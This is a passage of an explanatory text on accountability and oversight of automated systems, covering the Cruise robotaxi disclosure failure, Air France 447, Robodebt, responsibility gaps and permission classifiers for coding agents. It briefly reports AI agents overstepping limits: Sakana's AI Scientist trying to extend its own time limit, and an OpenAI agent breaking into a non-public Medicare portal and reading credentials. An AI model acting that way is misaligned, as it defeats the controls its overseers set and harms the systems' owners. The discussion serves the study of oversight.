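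Green's proposal would make the office test which promises it can keep. The office could plant 60 known mistakes among 300 suspensions and count how many of the 60 the caseworkers lift in a normal day. If they lift 20, two in three mistaken suspensions will probably survive the check. Requiring this evidence would delay useful systems as well as harmful ones, and public approval doesn't guarantee that anybody has read it. The proposal also sets a higher standard for algorithms than most offices have ever set for their staff. But the council would at least base its decision on how many mistakes caseworkers catch, rather than on their job description.

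### When a limit works better than a person

Sometimes the best solution is to make intervention unnecessary. An agent can delete a folder before anyone can reach a stop button. Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues therefore set limits in advance, such as a *deny list* of things the agent may never do, or a *sandbox*, a closed environment where its mistakes can't affect real systems. These limits still work when the overseer is tired, distracted or afraid of her manager. Uber, by contrast, relied on its test car's operator to handle emergencies, and the operator was looking away from the road.

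The EDPS also wants systems to halt or change what they are doing when they meet conditions they can't handle, and to notify the user clearly. When someone can define a harm in advance and a computer can detect it, an automatic stop will usually be faster and more reliable than a person.

The difficult part is defining the harm. An agent that is forbidden to delete a file might still overwrite it with a blank one. The agent also must not be able to change the limit, as Sakana's AI Scientist tried to do when its experiments ran out of time. Somebody still has to set the limit, and one developer in the interviews used the default settings and had barely looked at the alternatives.

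Detailed instructions can also defeat the purpose of using an agent. In the fruit-fly laboratory, researchers debated how much of the method to specify. The agent had to guess if they said too little, but by the time they had spelled out every step, they had done much of the scientific work themselves. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions but cost more to run with detailed ones.

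An automatic action can also cause an accident. The Boeing 737 MAX had a system that adjusted the stabiliser without the pilots' involvement. It sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly, and pilots who had too little training and information struggled to override it. The EDPS names this as a contributing factor in two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019. Pilots in that position need a working override and practice in using it.

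Stopping is safer than pushing the nose down, but it can still cause harm. Waymo's cars blocked traffic when they stopped to wait for an answer. The benefits office's suspension is also an automatic stop. It protects the office's money immediately, but the claimant has to wait for someone to read her file.

The office could reverse this by continuing every payment until a caseworker has reviewed the claim. If it thinks that too generous, its software could lift any suspension that nobody has reviewed within five days. Either rule would help the claimant with the doubled wage even if no caseworker opened her file. The office would make some overpayments and wouldn't recover all of them. But a backlog would cost the office money, which would give its managers a reason to hire more caseworkers.

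## Can a complete record take the place of giving an account?

Under any rule, the benefits office will sometimes stop money that a claimant is entitled to, and it will then owe her an explanation. The office might find it easier to send her the complete file, with the score, the wage data and the time of every step, and nobody could then accuse it of hiding anything. Cruise, the robotaxi company, took a similar approach with its regulators after a serious crash, and three weeks later California suspended its permit to operate driverless cars.

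### Forty-five seconds of video

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and then drove on for about 20 feet, dragging her underneath.

Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what the company had told officials about the crash. The investigators reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 employees and contractors. They interviewed no officials, so their report, which Cruise (2024) made public, mostly gives the company's side of its meetings with them.

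The car had recorded the dragging. Its full 45-second video combined nine camera views, one of which showed the car moving forward with the woman underneath. The video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system didn't notify anyone until it had processed the rest of the car's data, more than four hours later. By then an engineer had worked out from other data what had happened, and at 3:45 a.m. posted it in a chat channel with 77 employees. Managers discussed it at two early meetings. More than 100 employees knew before the first briefing, including some of those who would speak to officials.

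They planned to play the full video, let the "video speak for itself" and answer any questions. Before one meeting they prepared an answer about why the car had moved, which their notes call the "biggest issue candidly". But they didn't raise the issue themselves in any of that day's four meetings.

| Officials at the meeting | How the video played | Did they discuss the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
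| Mayor's office | Twice, with connection faults | No |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator | Kept freezing or going blank | No |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | With connection faults; the DMV says it never saw the dragging | No |
| City transport, police and fire officials | Without faults, as many as six times | Yes, after an official asked |

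The engineer who played the video was at home with a poor internet connection. In the NHTSA meeting, he also paused it after the first impact to take questions, and two colleagues said he never restarted it. At the end of that meeting, officials thanked Cruise and remarked that a video was worth a thousand words.

The fourth meeting is the best evidence for Cruise's plan. Cruise's staff again said nothing about the dragging, but this time the officials could see it. One official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath. They said yes and explained that the car had been trying to pull over. A record can therefore prompt the right questions if people see the crucial moment and someone is there to answer.

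### Why did the car move?

Each regulator was what Mark Bovens calls a forum, so Cruise had to give it an explanation, answer its questions and then face its judgement.

The video showed that the car had moved, but not why. Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to find the cause, which took until December. Its analysis, which Cruise published with the lawyers' report, describes a chain of errors:

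1. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane.
2. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the crash as a side collision.
3. After a side collision, the software's response was to pull over, whereas a frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop.
4. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stayed, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong.
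5. The car reached 7.7 miles an hour and stopped only because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault.

Exponent used records for much of this, including the car's sensor data. But its engineers also needed design documents, an inspection of the car and many meetings with Cruise's engineers. A regulator with the same data and no one to explain it would have struggled to pick out these five facts.

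Viewers also had to notice the dragging in the video for themselves. The Cruise executive who helped present the video to the mayor's office said she hadn't noticed it. Several employees recalled that some DMV officials were too shocked by the first collision to watch the rest. If Cruise had mentioned the dragging in a single sentence, all of them would have known about it.

That sentence would have had to be plain. Two employees recalled the engineer telling the DMV that the car had gone into a "minimal risk condition", the technical term for a safe, controlled stop. The officials probably knew the term, but they couldn't have learned from it that a woman was under the car.

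### Questions that nobody knew to ask

NHTSA came close to asking about the dragging. Before meeting with Cruise, it emailed the company to ask how the car had behaved after the impact, and whether the car or a remote assistant could tell that the pedestrian was trapped. The dragging was the most important part of the answer to the first question, but Cruise's staff didn't mention it.

During the meeting, someone remarked that the last thing you would want to do is move with a pedestrian underneath. Employees disagree about whether the engineer or an official said it first. The remark was probably about keeping the car still while rescuers freed the woman, but it could have led officials to think the car had never moved. Anyone from Cruise could have corrected this on the spot. Officials could also have corrected it themselves from the video file Cruise sent later that day, but only if they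 watched it closely and remembered the remark.

Cruise also controlled which parts of the record its regulators saw. On 10 October, the DMV asked for all nine camera views, starting a minute before the impact. Three days later, Cruise played it about nine minutes of footage from six cameras, leaving out the views that showed the impact and the dragging most clearly. One official felt the footage had skipped something. The DMV insisted on the original video, and Cruise uploaded it that day. According to its suspension order, the DMV had learned about the dragging from another government agency.

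In the benefits office, the claimant's complete file would show no call to her employer. She might reasonably ask why nobody called. The caseworker might have forgotten, thought a call was against the rules, or had 200 other files to review. The file would look the same in each case, but the claimant and the office need to know the reason because each one needs a different remedy.

### What the regulators could judge from the records

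NHTSA also requires written crash reports, including one within a day and another on the tenth day. Under the *Consent Order*, NHTSA's later settlement with Cruise, the reports have to describe what happened before, during and after the crash. Cruise left the reports largely to a paralegal, who said he didn't know about the dragging when he wrote the first one. Before filing the second, he asked colleagues whether there was any news of the incident, and in particular of the pedestrian. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning he had no news of her condition. The paralegal took this to mean there was no news of the incident either, and reported that there were no updates.

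NHTSA discovered the omissions by watching the video it had requested from Cruise. If NHTSA had received only Cruise's written account, it would have had little more than press reports to check that account against. The claimant should likewise get both an explanation and her complete file, since the file may show that the explanation is wrong.

It was harder to find out what Cruise's employees had known. A contractor had taken more than 100 photographs and videos at the scene, and some showed a trail of blood behind the car. They were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m., and more than 100 employees opened the database from 5:11 a.m. on. Access records showed who had opened it, but not whether they had viewed those files. A forensic check of the engineer's computer also couldn't determine which video he had shown the DMV.

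The investigators learned more from chat messages and meeting notes, because employees had written down what they knew and what worried them. This evidence existed only because they wrote candidly.

Even perfect evidence of what each person knew would not have settled what Cruise should have said. Some employees thought the crash reports had to cover only the collision itself. A highway patrol official told Cruise that it had an "affirmative duty" to tell officials things they hadn't asked about. The investigators agreed that Cruise should have volunteered the information, and considered it irrelevant whether the full video had played.

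The DMV suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October, citing both the danger to the public and the failure to disclose the dragging. Fines followed in 2024:

- In June, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) fined Cruise $112,500, the maximum allowed according to Claims Journal (2024). An earlier ruling by the CPUC gives the calculation, which is $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise hadn't told it the full details.
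- In September, NHTSA imposed a penalty of $1.5 million and at least two years of additional reporting.
- In November, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced a criminal fine of $500,000. Cruise avoided prosecution as long as it kept to the terms of a three-year agreement.

Cruise also paid the injured woman $8 million, according to SFist (2024). Cruise accepted Quinn Emanuel's findings and reported that nine employees, including leaders from its legal and government affairs teams, had left because of its poor response. Its chief executive had left too.

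The judgements about intent are hard to reconcile. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone set out to mislead regulators, though there was some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV didn't notice the dragging. But in its agreement with prosecutors, Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise, and a company may admit to a charge to avoid a trial. Both sides had the same messages and video, and people still had to decide what they proved.

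### Accountable in another sense

In *ethnomethodology*, the sociological study of how people make everyday life orderly, the word "accountable" has a different meaning. For Harold Garfinkel, who founded the field, conduct is accountable when other people can see it and make sense of it. People waiting for a bus stand so that a newcomer can tell there is a queue and where it ends. They don't owe her an explanation, and she has no power to penalise them. The London Underground controller who muttered numbers while he reworked the timetable made his work accountable to his colleague in this sense.

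In *Accounting for System Behaviour* (1997), Dourish applied this idea to software. He proposed that systems should present accounts of their own behaviour while they operate, so that users can understand what is happening and decide what to do next. For example, if a progress bar stops at 40% while a user is copying a file to another computer, she can't tell whether 40% of the file has arrived or her computer has only read that much from its own disk. If the system showed the data passing through each stage, she would know where the copying had stopped and what she could still rescue. The account has to come from the mechanism that does the copying, because a separately written description could stay the same while the software did something else.

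Cruise's car was not accountable in this sense even to its own staff. One employee who first saw the full video in the fourth meeting remembered thinking, "what the hell, why is the car moving again". The video didn't show the reason. If the recording had included a line such as "side collision detected, pulling over", viewers could have compared it with the picture of a woman in front of the car and seen the mistake.

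Such an account would have described the software accurately but been wrong about events on the street. The software did not track the woman once she was under the car, so a person watching the video had to supply what happened to her after that.

The two kinds of accountability can support each other. Cruise, for example, could have explained the crash sooner if the car's behaviour had been easier to understand. But an organisation can have one without the other. A benefits office could show claimants exactly how the system reached their scores and still refuse to answer their letters. A supplier that advertises "accountable AI" may be offering only a way to see how the system reaches its results.

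### When the regulator already knows what to ask

Some forums don't need a conversation. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, argues that accountability mainly serves to check that people have followed principles they have already settled. Accountability requires them to agree on who owes an account to whom, for what and by which standards, and whoever owes the account must be able to give it. Where these conditions hold and computers can measure what matters, a machine could do most of the reporting.

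The Acid Rain Program in the United States has worked roughly like this since 1995. Instruments in power-station chimneys measure sulphur dioxide emissions, and the operator sends hourly figures to the Environmental Protection Agency every quarter. Each station needs one allowance for every ton it emits in a year. If a station emits 10,000 tons and holds 9,950 allowances, its operator pays a fixed penalty for each of the 50 excess tons and gives up 50 future allowances. The operator doesn't have to explain why the station burned more coal, because no reason would change the result.

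When an instrument is out of action for a long time, the rules also require deliberately high estimates to fill the gap, so a station has little to gain from a broken instrument. People still test the instruments, and a named representative certifies the figures, but only to make sure the figures are right. The station is then judged on those figures alone.

Software could partly take over crash reporting. If NHTSA's form had included a field for how far the car travelled after first touching a person, software could have filled in "20 feet" within minutes, and a paralegal couldn't have left it out. But somebody would have had to think of including that field before the crash. The software also classified the crash as a side collision, so an automatic report would have repeated that error.

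The settlement with NHTSA uses both approaches. Cruise had to report regularly how many cars it operated in each postal district and how many miles they drove, both of which a computer could count. It also had to meet every quarter with NHTSA officials, who could ask about anything the reports didn't explain.

Lechterman also notes that an organisation can be accountable to one group and not to another. He cites Grant and Keohane's finding that the World Bank answers very well to the governments that authorise it and very badly to the people its decisions affect. Automatic reporting could widen this difference. The benefits office might send its ministry flawless monthly figures on suspensions and review times because the ministry chose the questions, but leave unanswered the questions of the claimant, who had no say in what was reported.

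Standards for AI are often still unsettled, but Lechterman thinks accounts can expose serious wrongdoing even when people disagree about the rules, and can be a first step towards better ones. For example, the DMV could judge Cruise's silence without a rule that specifically mentioned dragging.

### Twelve weeks before Australia could ask

Cruise's regulators at least knew about the crash. In 2026 the Australian government didn't know that an AI agent had entered one of its systems, so it didn't know to ask for an account.

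OpenAI had asked an unreleased model to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. According to Agência Brasil's *Austrália* (2026), the agent had difficulty finding the data and gained unauthorised access to non-public parts of a government statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. There it ran commands, read internal documents and login credentials, and saved files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

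The agent opened the non-public statistics on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August, while reviewing training incidents after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. It notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event, by emailing a publicly listed address. These dates come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

OpenAI presumably had a record of its agent's actions from the start, since it later found the breach by reviewing past incidents. But Australia could not use that record to hold the company to account until someone recognised what it showed and passed it on. Searching such records can be an enormous task. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was using AI models to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, at a cost of more than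 $500,000 a day. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, agreed that without the email the Medicare breach might never have come to light.

Kwon flew to Sydney to answer questions from a parliamentary committee on 6 October. He apologised and said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. The committee also asked why OpenAI hadn't contacted ministers directly. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes his answer that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. A log of the agent's actions couldn't have shown this, because the mistake was in how people at OpenAI understood their duty. The committee could also press him on what the company would do differently, and he said it would now notify those affected even before it fully understood an incident.

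An automatic notice would have served Australia better than the email did. Australia first needed to know whose agent had entered the portal, when, and which files it had opened. Software that detected the breach could have sent those facts within minutes, even if nobody at OpenAI yet knew why it had happened. OpenAI now monitors models during training, with an alarm for unauthorised use of the internet, and Kwon said this had allowed the company to alert the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. He also supported a legal duty to disclose such incidents. A law could set the deadline and contents of the first notice, and still require someone to appear in person to answer the committee's remaining questions.

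## Can responsibility and redress be handed to a system?

In Sydney, Jason Kwon apologised for what OpenAI's agent had done. The agent could have written an apology too, perhaps a better-worded one, but the committee would have had no use for it. The usual argument for why not runs like this:

1. To be responsible for a harm is to be a fit target of blame for it.
2. A fit target of blame can answer for what it did, and had enough knowledge and control to do something else.
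3. It also has something to lose, since otherwise blame and punishment would make no difference to it.
4. Current AI systems don't meet these conditions.
5. So nobody can hand responsibility to a current AI system.

The first two premises follow Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which argues that we hold someone responsible when she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs, or when resentment or praise is a proper reaction to her, and that doing so is fair only if she had control. The third reflects Bovens's point that an actor must be able to face consequences. On the fourth, *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) states that an AI can't be held legally responsible because it lacks legal personhood, intent or capacity. A language model can answer questions about its conduct, but the answers may not match what it did. A company can delete an agent, but nobody has shown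 that the agent loses anything by it.

Companies complicate this argument because they feel nothing either, yet the law treats them as persons and courts fine them. Lawmakers could similarly register an AI agent, make it hold a fund, and let its victims sue it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses agents that have no identifiable owner and trade from bank accounts they control. A compulsory fund might be the only source of money for their victims. But a fine on a company works because shareholders lose money and directors may lose their jobs, and a court can summon the directors. An agent's fund may have nobody behind it to summon, or a developer may have set it up to limit what they would have to pay. The argument therefore holds for blame, but it doesn't show that a machine can't pay compensation.

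### A lift that nobody controls

Matthias uses a candle to explain who normally answers for a device. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns her house down is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Everyone knows what a candle is supposed to do, so the buyer can control it. For a complicated machine, the manual provides this knowledge by listing what the machine will do, and whoever then switches it on accepts responsibility for the results.

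Nobody can write a complete manual for a machine that keeps learning. Matthias imagines lifts in an office tower that learn the building's traffic by trial and error. One leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The manufacturer also can't remove all such errors, since the lift learns by making them. If it is unjust to blame people for what they couldn't control, nobody is responsible for the missed meeting. Matthias calls this the *responsibility gap*, and he thought giving up such machines was not a realistic way to avoid it.

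The responsibility gap is narrower than the lift example suggests. The manufacturer couldn't predict that wait, but it knew that some people would wait too long and could have limited waits to five minutes. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) goes further and argues that human control persists, because nothing would have happened if a person hadn't started the system. Starting the system makes that person a cause of the harm, but the argument doesn't answer Matthias's doubt that she knew enough to deserve blame for it.

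The benefits office has less of an excuse than the lift's manufacturer, because it chose the threshold of 80 and knew that some suspensions would be mistakes. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), Matthias also focused on organisations, though much larger ones, saying that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

### Tracking and tracing

Engineers and managers can also try to prevent the gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for this in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons but meant the conditions to apply to other systems too.

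The first is *tracking*. The system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts those reasons depend on. Their example of a failure is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It gave good results until somebody showed it a husky in the snow. To test for tracking, one asks what the system would do if the relevant fact were different:

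- If the claimant had earned extra money, would the office's system have suspended her payment? Yes.
- If she had earned nothing extra and her employer had merely paid late, would it have left her payment alone? No.

The system fails because it tracks the size of a deposit instead of her entitlement. The office could fix this without a cleverer system by getting employers to mark late wages in their payroll reports. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest that a self-driving car that can't deal with pedestrians could have its own lane.

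The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may rightly blame her for those effects. The condition fails when these two kinds of understanding are split between different people. Suppose the developer knows that the score can't recognise a late payroll, but assumes that the office checks for this. The caseworker knows that her name is on the suspension, but thinks the score already accounts for late payrolls. Each has only half of the understanding that tracing requires, so neither could have been expected to prevent the mistaken suspension.

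Software can help a great deal with tracking, because an engineer can run thousands of altered files through the system and see which ones change the result. Tracing requires the office to train somebody and make sure she accepts the job.

Meeting both conditions doesn't make a system good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful control, which is why he is to blame. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a stricter view, on which the system must respond to good reasons, not just to the reasons of the person in charge. A benefits office that wants to save money by suspending people who won't appeal would fail this test. But the test is also harder to apply, because people would have to agree on what counts as a good reason before they could say whether anyone was in control.

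### Blaming the nearest person

When something goes wrong, people often find someone to blame, but it may be the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the operator takes the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

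Her first case is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. A relief valve opened as designed and then jammed, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks a newspaper ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. The operators had made the accident much worse, but designers had left out the indicator they needed, and managers had ignored trouble with clogged filters for weeks.

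In her second case, from June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot switched off, and two fairly inexperienced pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft themselves. One pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. A pilot has to push the nose down to recover from a stall, but the cockpit's design made the mistake hard to correct. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with his stick. When the nose was far too high, the computer rejected its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died.

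American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish points out that the rules for certifying an autopilot encourage this. An autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, so if the handover goes badly, only the pilot can have failed.

It can be hard to tell a moral crumple zone from deserved blame, because one first has to decide how much control the operator had. Elish herself says that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover. She also describes a case in which operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians, who had no way of knowing otherwise, that it hadn't delivered the dose. By the time the press heard about the accidents, investigators had spent months studying the causes and had blamed the manufacturer.

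### What the flight recorders left out

Evidence should therefore help to assign blame correctly, and flight recorders are among the best logs available. Searchers took two years to find Flight 447's recorders on the ocean floor. According to Estado de Minas' *Decisão judicial sobre acidente aéreo Rio-Paris será emitida em maio* (2025), the data confirmed that the accident began with the frozen sensors. But the recorders had also recorded, second by second, what the pilots did wrong.

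A flight recorder covers only the flight, so it couldn't show what Airbus had known beforehand. An Associated Press investigation, cited in WTOP News' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026), found that the company had known of problems with this type of sensor since at least 2002. A log like this can make a moral crumple zone worse, because it records the operator in detail and leaves out the managers.

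The French courts then drew opposite conclusions about the same crash. In 2023 a court acquitted Air France and Airbus, finding that they had been careless but that this had not certainly caused the crash. In May 2026 an appeal court convicted both of manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", as ETV Bharat's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports. The presiding judge said the first court had overlooked the chain of causes that led to the pilots' actions. Both companies said they would appeal. The courts had the same recordings but disagreed about what counts as a cause. The second court may have overcorrected, since the official investigators had included the crew's responses among the causes.

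The benefits office could avoid putting its caseworkers in the pilots' position by keeping a log that also covers their superiors. A log of only a caseworker's clicks will show that she upheld a suspension after 90 seconds. The log should also record who gave her 300 files that day, who set the threshold at 80, and who had heard that late payrolls cause false scores.

*AUDITA* (2026) proposes something similar for AI agents. Certificates would record who authorized an agent to do what, and investigators could use them with a record of the agent's conduct to work out what caused a harm. Santoni de Sio and a colleague (2021) divided Matthias's responsibility gap into four, and the proposal targets two of them: whether anyone is to blame and whether the public can get an account. The other two are whether the people involved understand their own part well enough to explain it, and whether they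 accept a duty to prevent harm. A certificate can't make a manager accept that duty, even if it states that she has it.

### Ten questions and 1,024 paths

Logs may also settle less when a person is more closely involved. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, distinguish three ways of including someone in an automated decision:

- In *trivial monitoring*, she can only let the system continue or stop it.
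- In *endpoint action*, the system does its work and then leaves one real choice to her.
- In *involved interaction*, she and the system take turns, and each step depends on the one before.

Involved interaction gives a caseworker the best chance of catching a mistake early, but it also makes it hard to say whose contribution caused the result. Suppose the scoring system asks her ten yes-or-no questions before it decides. The log records only one of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible sets of answers. To find out whether her fourth answer caused a wrongful suspension, an investigator would need to know what the system would have asked next if she had answered differently, and what she would have said then. If the system asks her only one question at the end, there are just two possible paths, and the log is nearly enough to show whether her answer caused the suspension.

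Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable, which seems too strong. An investigator could rerun the system from the fourth question, as AGDebugger reruns agents from an earlier message, but would have to guess the caseworker's later answers.

However, they sensibly conclude from it that courts shouldn't treat the operator as the default scapegoat, as they think happened after the crash in Tempe. When nobody can establish who caused the harm, they suggest looking at British rulings on asbestos. Workers who developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, had often breathed in asbestos at several workplaces, and doctors couldn't tell which employer's fibres had caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer pay damages in proportion to its share of the exposure.

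This meant that a worker lost part of his compensation whenever a former employer had gone out of business. Parliament changed the rule within months, so that he could claim the full amount from any one of his former employers. The same rule would suit people harmed by automated decisions. The claimant could recover the full amount from the benefits office, and the office could argue with the developer over their shares.

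### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people without using machine learning. People on welfare reported their income every fortnight, but the tax office often held only a total for the year. The scheme's main calculation was to divide that total evenly across the year and treat the result as what the person had earned each fortnight.

Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, which is 13 fortnights, and claims benefits for the other 13, when she earns nothing. Under a simplified benefit rule, she loses 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 in a fortnight. She reports everything correctly and owes nothing. The scheme would calculate:

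- average income: 13,000 ÷ 26 = A$500 a fortnight
- supposed overpayment: (500 − 100) × 0.5 = A$200 a fortnight
- supposed debt: 200 × 13 = A$2,600

Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose wage never changes. It would even have helped the claimant in the benefits office, because her February and March wages average out to her usual one. But the average was often wrong for the many people on welfare who have irregular work.

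Before Robodebt, officials treated a mismatch with tax data as a reason to investigate, and could ask an employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to explain the mismatch, sometimes years later, and if she couldn't, the department generally used her average income. Like the subpostmasters accused on the basis of Horizon's figures, she had to disprove a computer's calculation with evidence she might not have. If her old employer had closed, for example, she could end up in debt because she couldn't get her payslips.

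From 2017, members of the appeals tribunal cancelled individual debts because an average income didn't prove that anyone had been overpaid. The department didn't appeal these decisions, and it went on averaging other people's incomes. It stopped in November 2019, the same month the government conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was unlawful.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that this kind of averaging would need a change in the law, and that the proposal to cabinet left this out. In 2024 a separate inquiry found that 12 current and former public servants had broken their code of conduct.

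In 2020 the government promised A$721 million in refunds, and later that year settled a class action for a further A$112 million in compensation. The commission's hearings then revealed more about what officials had known, and lawyers for the victims reopened the claim. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval. Software could have calculated the refunds, since the department's records showed how it had arrived at each debt, but people had to question witnesses and read old advice to discover that officials had ignored a legal warning.

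### Paying without blaming

Automatic payments could still have spared many of those people a long wait. If the claimant's employer corrects its payroll report in April, the benefits office's software could match the correction to her suspension that night, lift the suspension, and pay what she is owed plus £200 for the trouble. Nobody would have to admit a mistake, and she wouldn't have to know that she could appeal.

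*Strict liability* means the office pays whether or not it is at fault, and it can improve the office's behaviour without blaming anyone. Of the office's 300 daily suspensions, 60 are mistakes, so it would pay £12,000 a day in extra compensation. Checking all 300 properly, at 15 minutes each, would take 75 hours, or a day's work for about ten caseworkers. If each caseworker costs £200 a day, the office could spend £2,000 to avoid most of the £12,000.

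Insurance spreads the cost of accidents. Matthias mentions insurance and taxation as ways for society to pay for accidents that are nobody's fault. The victim gets her money, but an office whose premium stays the same however many mistakes it makes has little financial reason to make fewer.

The European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024) extends strict liability to software, including AI, for products sold after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a claimant who lost only her housing money would have to rely on other law.

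Any such scheme needs to identify who should pay. An AI agent could carry an identifier that links it to its operator, much as a number plate links a car to its keeper. If Australia's Medicare portal had required one, officials might have traced OpenAI's agent in June instead of waiting for an email in September. Agents that steal credentials would get round this requirement, so identifiers work best for operators who are willing to be identified.

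All these payments also depend on somebody recognising a mistake. If Robodebt's designers had added automatic refunds, the software would have refunded almost nobody, because the debts were correct under its own rule. The office could also program its system to apologise with every refund, but the apology would not show the claimant that anyone had read her file.

The families of Flight 447 also wanted more than money. *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash* (Bir, 2026) reports that the 2023 acquittal still acknowledged civil liability, so compensation didn't depend on a conviction. Some families followed the case for another three years, although the maximum fine was €225,000 per company, less than €1,000 for each person who died. Daniele Lamy, who lost her son, welcomed the verdict as one that put safety above economic interests. Nelson Faria Marinho, whose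 son also died, remained unsatisfied because he wanted executives to go to prison. The crash also led to new rules on speed sensors and pilot training, which may protect people who will never receive compensation.

### A right to a person and a right to reasons

European law gives people some rights to an answer as well as to money. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. It allows exceptions if a contract requires the decision, the person has explicitly consented to it, or a law authorises it. Under the first two exceptions, the person has the right to get a human to intervene, to put their side and to contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards of its own.

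The benefits office suspends payments before anyone has looked at them, so it would probably need a law of this kind. Having someone pass on the score wouldn't necessarily change that. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders use, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Chiodo and colleagues say the lender's employee appeared to make a real choice at the end but in practice was only monitoring. A caseworker who upholds nearly every suspension after 96 seconds might not count as human involvement either.

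Article 86 of the AI Act also applies when a person makes the final decision. It covers most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, when an organisation bases a decision with legal or similarly serious effects on a system's output. Someone who believes that such a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

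The right to an explanation and the right to contest a decision are more useful together. The claimant would learn from an explanation that her doubled wage raised the score, so she would know to send a letter from her employer, when she might otherwise have sent six months of rent receipts. But if she had no right to contest the decision, the office might not have to read her letter.

But both rights belong to one person and concern one decision. Even if every claimant with a late payroll contests her suspension and wins, the office can pay them one at a time and keep suspending others, as the Australian department did when it lost at the tribunal.

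## Can AI models that read context do the overseeing?

Claimants who never contest a suspension would be better off if someone read every file before the money stopped. That would take about ten caseworkers in the benefits office. A language model could read all 300 files each day, including the bank statements and any notes of phone calls.

Ackerman conceded in 2000 that he couldn't rule out a new technique that would close the social-technical gap. In *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap*, Liao and Xiao (2023) apply his argument to language models and expect a gap to remain. They want developers to test models in the settings where people will use them, and to disclose what tests that take fewer resources leave out. So far, much of the relevant evidence comes from software development, where models already approve or block an agent's commands.

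### An approver that doesn't tire

Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, originally asked its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rates don't prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read plans more critically than a long series of permission prompts.

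Auto mode passes these decisions to a *classifier*, in this case a language model that allows or blocks each action:

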